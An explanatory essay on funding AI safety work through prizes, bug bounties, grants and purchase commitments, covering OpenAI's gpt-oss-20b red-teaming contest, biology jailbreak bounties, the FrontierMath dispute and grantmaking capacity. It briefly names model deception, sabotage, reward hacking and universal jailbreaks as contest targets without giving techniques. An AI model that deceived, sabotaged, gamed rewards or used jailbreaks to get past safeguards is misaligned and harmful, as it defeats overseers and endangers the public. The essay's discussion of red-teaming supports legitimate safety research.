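In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models and offered $500,000 to people who could find new safety problems in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, by deliberately attacking it (red teaming). According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), the model runs on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory, so entrants needed no special access and little computing power. Teams of up to five had 21 days, and ten winning teams were to split the prize money equally (Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025)).

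OpenAI chose the topics, which included deception, sabotage and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without really doing its task. Each team could report up to five problems, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The judges considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the finding was new and whether they could reproduce it. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI. The others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

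The contest attracted over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), but most never submitted anything. Counts of entries range from 207 to more than 600. The purse therefore came to about $800 to $2,400 per entry, or 11 to 32 hours of work for an academic on $75 an hour. The small contests in the earlier comparison paid a similar amount per entry, though most had much smaller purses.

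Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praises OpenAI for inviting outsiders to look for problems, but asks who decides which risks matter and what counts as evidence. The contest asked for new kinds of failure and gave little attention to known harms, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She also wants OpenAI to explain how it would act on the findings. Her article appeared two days after the contest opened, so it criticizes the contest's design, not its results.

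A developer can reasonably answer the complaint about known harms by saying that it doesn't need to pay strangers to report problems it already knows about, since a prize for those reports would add little. That defence works only if the developer is dealing with the known problems, and Weedon points out that OpenAI had not made clear what they were or whether it had addressed them.

This also made novelty hard to judge. An OpenAI employee might know that the company had already found a flaw, but the entrants and the other judges could not check this. OpenAI could have given a third party a sealed list of known flaws before the contest opened. If a judge then rejected an entry because the company already knew about the flaw, the third party could check the list without publishing it.

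### Bug bounties for closed models

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws in a product. OpenAI has used bounties to test the safeguards that stop its closed models from helping with dangerous biology. Participants look for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list.

| | gpt-oss-20b challenge, 2025 | GPT-5 bounty, 2025 | GPT-5.5 bounty, 2026 |
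|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Open entry | Vetted applicants and invited specialists | Vetted applicants and invited specialists |
| Task | Find new problems in any of several areas | Get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | Get answers to five biology questions |
| Main award | $50,000 for each of ten teams | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
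| Other awards | None | $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

The terms come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The tasks are much narrower than those in the gpt-oss-20b challenge but much easier to judge, because a prompt either gets all the answers or it doesn't. A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard has failed, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, as with any unclaimed prize.

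The main award goes only to the first success. A second team that finds a different way past the safeguards can't count on being paid, although the developer needs to fix both weaknesses. A sponsor who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible should pay for each distinct one.

The developer is also the only legitimate buyer for a jailbreak of its own model. Announcing the award beforehand spares researchers from having to bargain, but the developer still chooses the amount. A $25,000 award is about what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a week. For a researcher with a one-in-twenty chance of winning, its expected value is $1,250, which covers less than 17 hours of work at $75 an hour.

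Secrecy is easier to justify in a bounty for biological jailbreaks than in most safety research, because a published jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. That protects the public while OpenAI fixes the problem, but it lets the company decide whether the public learns that its safeguards failed.

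Supporters of developer involvement argue that it leads to quick fixes. This argument is good for bounties on closed models but weaker for gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Weedon notes that, under the model's licence, OpenAI also gives up the power to enforce safeguards or withdraw access. The contest could still help OpenAI and others build safer models later.

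### Letting outsiders run the contest

A developer can pay for a contest without running it. OpenAI sponsored *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*, a jailbreaking competition with more than $100,000 in prizes, but Learn Prompting, a company that teaches people to use AI, organised it. The AI Safety Fund does something similar with grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors and more than $10 million, mainly for new ways to test models. They chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to administer it, with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. The UK's Alignment Project combines developers' money with public funding.

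Pooling money from several companies makes it harder for one of them to steer research away from its own weaknesses. It doesn't help with questions that all of them would prefer to avoid, such as whether they are releasing models too quickly. An organiser that hopes for more money next year may also avoid embarrassing its sponsors without being asked.

Delaney suggests that employees of AI companies could endow a major prize with clear criteria and independent judges. He thinks this would reduce, but not remove, the reputational risk researchers run by taking money from people at AI companies. An endowment also prevents donors from threatening to stop paying. However, if the endowment stays in AI company shares, the prize fund gains when those companies do well.

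Organisers can also avoid the leading developers. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a contest at the security conference DEF CON that used an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit. Entrants could submit reports through software from the UK government's AI institute or a specialist company, and a panel of judges assessed the reports. But the model was less advanced than GPT-4, so the contest revealed less about the strongest systems.

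### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25%. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and it did not yet explain that the company had access to many of the problems and solutions (Fortune (2025); Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*).

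There was no prize money, but a record score is valuable publicity. OpenAI was much like a company that sponsors a contest, sees most of the questions and then wins.

The arrangement became more widely known when a contractor for Epoch complained about it in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch would use them (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had limited what Epoch could disclose, but that Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors.

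OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. A developer can also gain an advantage without training on a test, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the data to guide o3's development at all, but outsiders could not check this.

Besiroglu pointed to an extra safeguard, a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch was still preparing it. The Decoder reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the separate set. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't show that the original was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power.

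The secrecy also hurt OpenAI. The economist Paul Romer recalls in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that many people did not believe the 25% score. Even if the score was genuine, an independent test at the time would have made it more persuasive.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, which US senators from both parties introduced in February, would let AI developers help pay for government prizes. The NSF would run contests in fields from health to cybersecurity, with AI safety, robustness and interpretability among the eligible topics. It would have to publish a well-defined problem, measures of success and a way to check the results for each contest, which would exclude many safety goals that are hard to specify.

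Each winner would receive at least $1 million, or at least $10 million in a required contest on cancer. Awards of $50,000, like the ten in OpenAI's challenge, would be too small, and ten winners would cost at least $10 million. American frontier developers could enter, but individual winners would have to be US citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many foreign students at American universities.

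Under the bill, the NSF could accept money from companies but could not take it into account when choosing winners. This largely repeats existing law, which forbids agencies from giving donors special consideration in return for their money. A company could still influence the choice of problems by donating only to contests it likes. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the NSF to consult the White House science office and seek public input on which problems to choose.

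Private-sector judges would be allowed. Under the existing prize law, as published by FindLaw, a judge may not work for an entrant, have a financial interest in one, or have a family or financial relationship with an individual who enters. So if Anthropic entered a contest, its employees and shareholders could not judge it. But the rule covers only ties to entrants, so if OpenAI paid for a federal contest to find flaws in its own model and did not compete, the rule would not stop its employees from judging the entries. A red-teaming contest would need another rule against judges with an interest in the model being tested.

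The bill has made little progress. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* describes it as a repeat attempt. The House science committee approved a group of AI bills in June 2026, but this bill was not among those listed in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In September, the bill-tracking site PolicySoup still showed the House version in committee, with no votes. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

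A House discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a different prize programme with no minimum award. The draft would also require a study of whether federal prizes had produced technology that would not have existed otherwise, and whether grants or contracts would have worked just as well. Few contest organisers have tried to answer these questions.

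### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. It would have let the FrontierMath contributors decide whether to work on a project for OpenAI, and Epoch now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. A sponsor should disclose who paid, who owns the test and who can see the answers. But disclosure only warns people about a conflict of interest and doesn't remove it, so a contest with a lot at stake needs other protections too.

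Another option is recusal, in which judges step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Suppose seven judges score each entry out of ten, and the three from the sponsoring company each mark down an entry with an embarrassing finding by two points. The entry's average falls by about 0.9 points, which could easily keep it from winning a prize in a close contest. There is no evidence that OpenAI's judges did this, but recusal would have ruled it out.

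A company that recuses itself from judging can still contribute its expertise. The US health department, HHS, notes in its guidelines that the law defines judges as the people who select the winners. A developer's engineers could therefore help to reproduce a flaw or explain how the model works, and leave the scoring to others.

Very strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave a contest with too few judges or entrants. One Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contest excluded anyone with a material business or financial relationship with a judge. Many AI safety experts have worked for a developer, received its credits or collaborated with its staff. A workable rule might stop the sponsor's employees and shareholders from voting and require everyone else to disclose their connections.

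If a developer competes, a third party should hold a hidden test, and the test has to exist before anyone announces a score. The number of problems limits how precisely the test can check that score. Epoch planned a hidden set of 50. A model with a true solve rate of 25% on such problems would usually solve between 7 and 18 of them, while one with a true rate of 2% would rarely solve more than three. A set of 50 can therefore expose a hugely inflated score, but it can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 25% from one of 20%.

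A hidden test can also lose its value once a third party uses it on a closed model, because the questions pass through the developer's servers and the company might keep them. The third party needs either a written agreement that the developer won't store the questions or a supply of new ones.

Separate divisions can protect outside teams from a competitor with far more computing power and better models. The academics in the earlier example needed a $14.4 million prize when they had a one-in-eight chance of winning. If a developer enters and wins half the time, their chance falls to one in 16, and the required prize doubles to $28.8 million. On average, half of that money goes to the developer. With a separate division, the sponsor can offer the academics $14.4 million and let the developer compete only for recognition. Delaney similarly suggests limiting some prizes to work done outside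 frontier companies, because outsiders will respond more to the money. The rules would need to cover teams that a developer funds or gives special access, because the developer could otherwise compete through them.

Outside teams also need a right to publish, agreed before they start work. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and a similar rule would suit most safety contests on closed models. Waiting protects people less when the model is open-weight, and users who never install the fix may need the warning most. For biological risks, a team could report that the safeguard failed and how long the developer took to fix it, while keeping the prompt secret. The sponsor could also publish a list of the accepted findings and its response to each, which would answer much of Weedon's criticism.

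## When do grants work better than prizes?

A grant doesn't require a fair, hard-to-manipulate test, as a contest does, because the funder pays before there is any result to test. But the funder has to choose among proposals, and it usually can't get its money back if a researcher does poor work or none at all.

### Why pay before seeing results?

Prizes shut out capable researchers who have no savings or backers, and even funders that offer prizes recognise this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gives grants, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier labs check one another's security. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), SFF will also consider grants for people preparing such inspections.

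Grants also suit goals that nobody can specify in advance. Maurer and Scotchmer describe NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which spent $4 million a year on ideas for space propulsion. It gave up to $75,000 to explore an idea and up to $500,000 to validate a promising one. Some projects reworked decades-old ideas, and critics said that another contradicted the known laws of physics. But NASA took up one idea, a magnetic "sail" pushed by the solar wind. Nobody could have written prize rules for that sail before someone thought of it. The small first grants also limited how much the agency lost on bad ideas.

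Failed research can be useful too, if other people hear about it. Suppose ten groups are each considering spending $200,000 to test the same method for detecting deception. If the first group finds that the method doesn't work and publishes the result, the other nine save $1.8 million between them. A prize competitor might keep the failure secret. Even if it published, its rivals would have reason to doubt the report, since it wants them to drop out. A funder can make publication a condition of the grant.

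### How repeated grants discipline researchers

A researcher who already has the money could do nothing and, in Maurer and Scotchmer's phrase, "go to the beach". The funder often can't enforce the promise to do the work, but it can refuse to fund that researcher again. Maurer and Scotchmer show when this threat is enough. If G is the size of each grant, c the cost of doing the work, λ the number of good ideas the researcher has per year and r the yearly discount rate, the researcher will do the work if

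c ≤ (λ/r) × (G − c).

The left side is what the researcher saves by doing nothing. The right side is the present value of all future grants, minus the cost of the work. Researchers with many ideas have more to lose, so they stay honest for a smaller grant. Those with few ideas would have to cheat to profit, and they lose their funding once they do. The funder doesn't need to know beforehand which researchers are which.

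The next table applies this condition to the $200,000 scanner project, with a discount rate of 5%. The last four rows extend the model to situations common in AI safety.

| Situation | Smallest grant that makes honest work pay |
|---|---|
| One good idea a year, long career | $210,000 |
| One good idea every four years, long career | $240,000 |
| One good idea a year, but the funder pays for only a quarter of them | $240,000 |
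| One good idea a year, with a 30% chance each year of leaving the field | $270,000 |
| One good idea a year, each with a one-in-five chance of working, and no more grants after any failure | $1,050,000 |
| The funder will never give another grant | No amount is enough |

The threat of losing future grants is weaker for researchers who expect to leave the field soon. Many AI safety researchers could take a job at a frontier developer, where a funder's refusal would matter little to them. In a new field, researchers may also doubt that the funding will last. A one-off funder can't make this threat, although researchers may still worry about their reputation with other funders.

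If a funder treats honest failure as cheating, researchers expect to lose their funding soon even if they work hard, so only a very large grant makes the work worthwhile. The grant would be $1,050,000, slightly more than the $1 million prize that the same project needs, and the funder would have to pay it whether or not the project succeeded. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that their argument needs changing when honest researchers can fail. For risky research, a funder has to be able to tell whether a project failed despite careful work or because of neglect, for instance by reading the code and experimental records.

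In the model, researchers care only about money, though most real researchers also care about their work. The model still explains why a funder that can't observe creativity has to overpay some people. To include researchers who have one idea every four years, the funder must offer everyone $240,000, although the most productive researchers would have done the work for $210,000.

### Long grants in the life sciences

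*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether patience with early failure leads to better research, as Manso's theory predicts. It compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private US foundation, with scientists who relied on standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. HHMI appoints people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and usually renews them at least once. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it phases out the money over two years. The NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a defined project and are hard to renew without results.

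Because HHMI chooses scientists who are already successful, Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, rather than with average biologists. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the 73 HHMI investigators, and compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

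HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. Azoulay and colleagues take these weak papers as a sign of more risk-taking, but the share of weak papers hardly changed because total output rose by about as much. The investigators' moves into new topics are better evidence that they explored more.

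HHMI may also have chosen promising people using signs that don't appear in their publication records. Its investigators received more money and prestige as well as more time, and the study can't fully separate these effects. The study also compares two kinds of grant, so it is more direct evidence for long grants over short ones than for grants over prizes.

AI safety grants are often shorter than either kind. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), single projects typically last six months to two years. One reason is that models change quickly, so a five-year plan could be out of date after a year. Long-term support for a person or team avoids this problem because the recipients can change their plans. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 with €50 million, follows this approach by funding people and new organisations instead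 of fixed projects.

### Who pays for AI safety grants?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, philanthropists and AI developers. The £27 million fund included £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed every application, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

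The grant winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists who want to make the results of training more predictable. Neither group would have had an obvious contest to enter. The institute planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The threat of losing future grants motivates researchers less when they don't know whether there will be any.

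Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, planned to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call for technical safety research. Applicants started with a 300-word summary, and grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 total covers much more than the call, so it doesn't show how much the call paid out.

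The foundation has since moved towards larger grants that its own staff initiate. It approved $160 million, four times the planned budget of the 2025 call, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also approved $10 million for an institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had awarded over $10 million to 27 safety projects by July 2025 (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). It ran three more calls for proposals in 2026. Decisions on two were due in the summer, but by 1 November Manifund had found no announced winners from any of the three.

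Several other large funders have appeared or grown quickly. These are Manifund's estimates, some of them best guesses, for the year 2026:

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving | How researchers could apply on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly through specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Occasional calls, none open |
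| Macroscopic | $100 million | By email, but it doesn't answer most proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
| SFF | $64 million | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Open applications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Occasional calls, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Open applications |

The 13 funders that Manifund lists expect to give a total of about $1.9 billion, though this counts some money twice. Only about 8% of it comes from funders that take general applications, so an unknown researcher can enter an open contest more easily than they can apply for most of this money.

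Much of the new money also depends on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI lists independent testing among the work the foundation will support. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for outside scrutiny could shrink just when people have more reason to want it. Coefficient Giving is less exposed for now, because most of its money comes from a fortune made at Facebook.

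### Scarce evaluators and familiar names

Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that the field has too few people able to assess proposals for the money available. Muehlhauser works at Coefficient Giving, where he expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had already closed one open call so that staff could spend more time finding founders for new organisations. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that ACX Grants, a smaller funder, also lacked the capacity to evaluate some proposals in enough depth. It funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas for this reason.

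An occasional SFF evaluator replied that SFF hires people part-time for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. The evaluator argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. Muehlhauser answered that some of those organisations wanted a wider range of funders or were waiting for his colleagues to review them, and that private information made him doubt some of SFF's choices. Setting up new organisations takes much more staff time than answering applications, so the evaluator could be right about applications and Muehlhauser about new organisations.

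Funders short of time tend to rely on people and subjects they know. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation with $12 million to give away, considers only researchers nominated by established experts, and its *Grantmaking* gives limited evaluation capacity as the reason. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the 21 research areas in its 2025 call were biased towards those its evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. The high bar may have been sensible, since such proposals are hard to judge, but it leaves out some of the unusual ideas that grants are supposed to make possible.

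Evaluators also disagree about what deserves funding. SFF expected Freedom, one of three tracks in its main 2026 round, to give $2 million to $4 million, but the track gave $31.2 million, more than the other two combined. The head of the organisation that runs SFF's grant process said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they recommended did not go forward. SFF now asks a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. The panel provides more information but takes more of the experts' time.

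### The cost of applying

Unsuccessful grant applicants lose the time they spent on their proposals, while losing teams in a prize contest have paid for the research itself. Suppose a first application to the Alignment Project takes 20 hours and a full proposal takes another 60. At $75 an hour, 800 first applications and 101 full proposals would cost about $1.7 million, or 5% of the fund. If all 800 applicants had also written full proposals, the cost would have been $4.8 million, so using two stages would have saved about two-thirds of the effort.

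The time spent on applications matters more for small funds. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. If every applicant had spent 20 hours applying, their time would have been worth about $870,000 at $75 an hour, nearly as much as the grants. A funder offering $30,000 should ask applicants to do much less work than one offering $1 million.

BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers grants of up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,200. A grant of this size can pay for a first experiment or a few weeks of work, which helps people without a reputation build one. It can't support a research team, so successful recipients still need to persuade a larger funder.

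### Letting individuals decide

Funders can also save time by delegating decisions. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), about 40 people can approve fast "Speculation Grants", each from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, $6.15 million had already been paid out as Speculation Grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Manifund similarly gives budgets to individual "regrantors". Coefficient Giving has delegated to a lesser extent, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator.

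Delegating budgets to individuals helps unusual ideas get funded, because a proposal needs only one supporter. Suppose each of 40 people independently has a 5% chance of liking a proposal. A committee would almost certainly reject it, but if all 40 read it and any one of them can fund it, it has an 87% chance of being funded. Bad proposals also become more likely to be funded, so delegated budgets suit cheap projects that can do little harm, and a funder should keep a second check on work that could reveal dangerous capabilities. Paying quickly also makes mistakes harder to undo. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid out an earlier Speculation Grant.

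### Checking what grants achieved

Funders publish far more about their grants than about the results. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a major source of small AI safety grants, announced its closure in August 2026. Its last narrative report covers grants made up to March 2024, and its successor had published no grants by November 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes model safety, but it had not listed them by November. Coefficient Giving follows its grantees, and Muehlhauser considers this experience one of its main strengths. But much of what it learns is private, so other funders can't use it to decide whom to support.

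Without such checks, repeated grants do much less to discipline researchers. A funder that never looks at what researchers did can't cut off those who did nothing, and it may keep supporting a team because it is familiar. Checking can be cheap. At $75 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time costs $1,500, or 0.75% of a $200,000 grant. But the people best able to check are often the ones funders need to assess new proposals.

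The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, gives both grants and prizes for finished work. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, and has paid another $75,000 in prizes. The prizes can reach people who might never have written a convincing proposal. To award them, the fund also has to examine results, which could help it decide whom to support next.

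## Can a promise to buy create a supply of safety products?

Some safety goals require a product to be manufactured in large numbers as well as invented, such as a device that thousands of data centres would have to install. Grants and prizes usually stop before mass production. Under an advance market commitment, the funder promises a price before the supplier invests, then pays it for each unit that users take up.

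### Why suppliers want a promise first

Suppose a company must spend $50 million to develop a device that limits what a data centre can do, and each device costs $5,000 to make. If it sells 10,000 devices, it must charge $10,000 each to break even. Once it has spent the $50 million, however, a large buyer can push the price down towards $5,000, because even $6,000 is better for the company than no sale. This is the sole-buyer problem from earlier, which economists call hold-up.

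*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models this problem with a firm that first pays for research and factories, then bargains with a donor who buys on behalf of a poor country. For the device, suppose the buyer values each one at $15,000 and the company can keep 30% of the gap between that value and the production cost. At the resulting price of $8,000, the company would recover only $30 million of its $50 million investment. It therefore would not invest, even though the devices would be worth $50 million more than their total cost.

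A funder can solve this by guaranteeing $10,000 per device in a binding contract before the company invests. A subsidy with no fixed price would help less, because the buyer and the company would still bargain over the rest of the price, and the buyer would capture 70% of the subsidy by offering less.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In the mid-2000s, the bacterium pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, mainly in rich countries, and versions for the strains common in poorer countries were in late trials when donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, launched the commitment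 in 2009. According to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*, the World Bank held the money and promised to pay on schedule even if a donor defaulted.

Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms. Gavi wanted 200 million doses a year. Each manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply part of that target at a base price of no more than $3.50 per dose, and received the same share of the $1.5 billion. For example, a manufacturer that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, received $375 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 per dose on about the first 20% of doses. An independent committee checked that each vaccine met a written specification.

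Tying the subsidy to promised supply gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories. If the fund had instead paid $3.50 on every dose until the money ran out, a lone supplier making 50 million doses a year would have collected it all in under nine years, ignoring interest, and one making 100 million in just over four. Kremer and colleagues show that if the unspent money earns interest for the supplier, the slower firm loses nothing by waiting, so the subsidy gives it no reason to expand.

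Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists the contracts that followed:

| Signed | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Base price at signing | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $3.50 | $225 million each |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $3.50 | $135 million each |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
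| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

GSK's first contract shows what a supplier could earn. It covered 300 million doses, and the $225 million subsidy was enough for an extra $3.50 on 64.3 million of them. GSK later cut its base price to $3.05 from 2017. If it delivered 30 million doses in each year from 2012 to 2021, its revenue was:

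| Doses | Number | Price received | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the subsidy | 64.3 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Without the subsidy, to the end of 2016 | 85.7 million | $3.50 | $300 million |
| From 2017 | 150 million | $3.05 | $457.5 million |
| **Total** | **300 million** | **$4.03 on average** | **$1,207.5 million** |

The subsidy was only 19% of this revenue, but GSK would have received all of it in a little over two years, which helped the company recover the cost of its factories early.

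The special fund supplied only about 29% of the $4.2 billion that Gavi had paid out for pneumococcal vaccines and related costs by the end of 2019. Gavi's ordinary budget paid the base price of the vaccines, with small contributions from the countries. A donor who copied only the subsidy would therefore have left most of the bill unpaid. Suppliers also carried more risk than one might expect from a "commitment", because the standard contract guaranteed purchases of only 20%, 15% and 10% in its first three years.

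Gavi bought 7 million doses in 2010, 100 million in 2014 and 161 million in 2019. Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021) gives 139 million for the final year, which brings the total to about 1.16 billion. By then, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine, although purchases never reached the target of 200 million a year.

*Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that donors withdrew the fund's remaining money two days after the third manufacturer, the Serum Institute, signed its contract. Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 billion pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* reports that $177.5 million went to Covid-19 vaccines. The pandemic was a good reason to move the money, but companies still developing a pneumococcal vaccine lost the chance to compete for it.

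### Did the promise make a difference?

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the same three economists compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought both over a similar period but had no advance market commitment for rotavirus. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

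This comparison is suggestive, but it involves only one other vaccine, and the two could have spread at different speeds for other reasons. Kremer and colleagues also helped design the commitment. They acknowledge that nobody knows when companies would have supplied the vaccine without it. Gavi's final evaluation compared the vaccine with three others and concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high anyway.

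*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the commitment did not speed up research, because a vaccine already existed and rival manufacturers had started work before the scheme began. The final evaluation also found no evidence of faster research into new vaccines, although it credited the commitment with encouraging vials that hold several doses, which lowered costs. Snyder told Kudymowa and colleagues that the designers had deliberately chosen a product close to completion. That answers the charge that the pilot failed, but it also means the pilot provides little evidence about whether a promise to buy can get something invented.

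MSF also argues that the price was too high, and that the designers knew too little about manufacturers' costs to negotiate well. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little was more dangerous than offering too much, because children would have died if the manufacturers had refused. They calculate that if the money saved could buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, a base price of $2 would have been the better offer only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5%. If it could buy one for $150, the lower price would have been better at risks up to 25%. Their defence depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the money. They also concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

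The last major complaint is about competition. GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund, and the Serum Institute 5%. Gavi had held back part of the money to attract new suppliers, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter, though it also received direct research funding. A shortage of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, but the final evaluation found that forecasts were generally too optimistic and that this reduced manufacturers' confidence in Gavi. An AI safety funder could find demand even harder to forecast, because there are no records of past sales.

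### Finished and unfinished products

When a product is nearly finished, the main problem is getting firms to build enough capacity. The subsidy has to be larger for a product that is far from ready, because it also has to pay for research that may fail. A funder that reserves money for latecomers in order to have several suppliers weakens the reward for being first.

A distant product is harder to specify too. A firm might meet every written requirement and still produce something that nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues suggest asking users to pay a small part of the price, because users would refuse to pay even a little for a useless product. They think even the pneumococcal scheme's payment of $0.20 per dose may have been too much for a vaccine that had already gone through trials, because it could have discouraged countries from joining.

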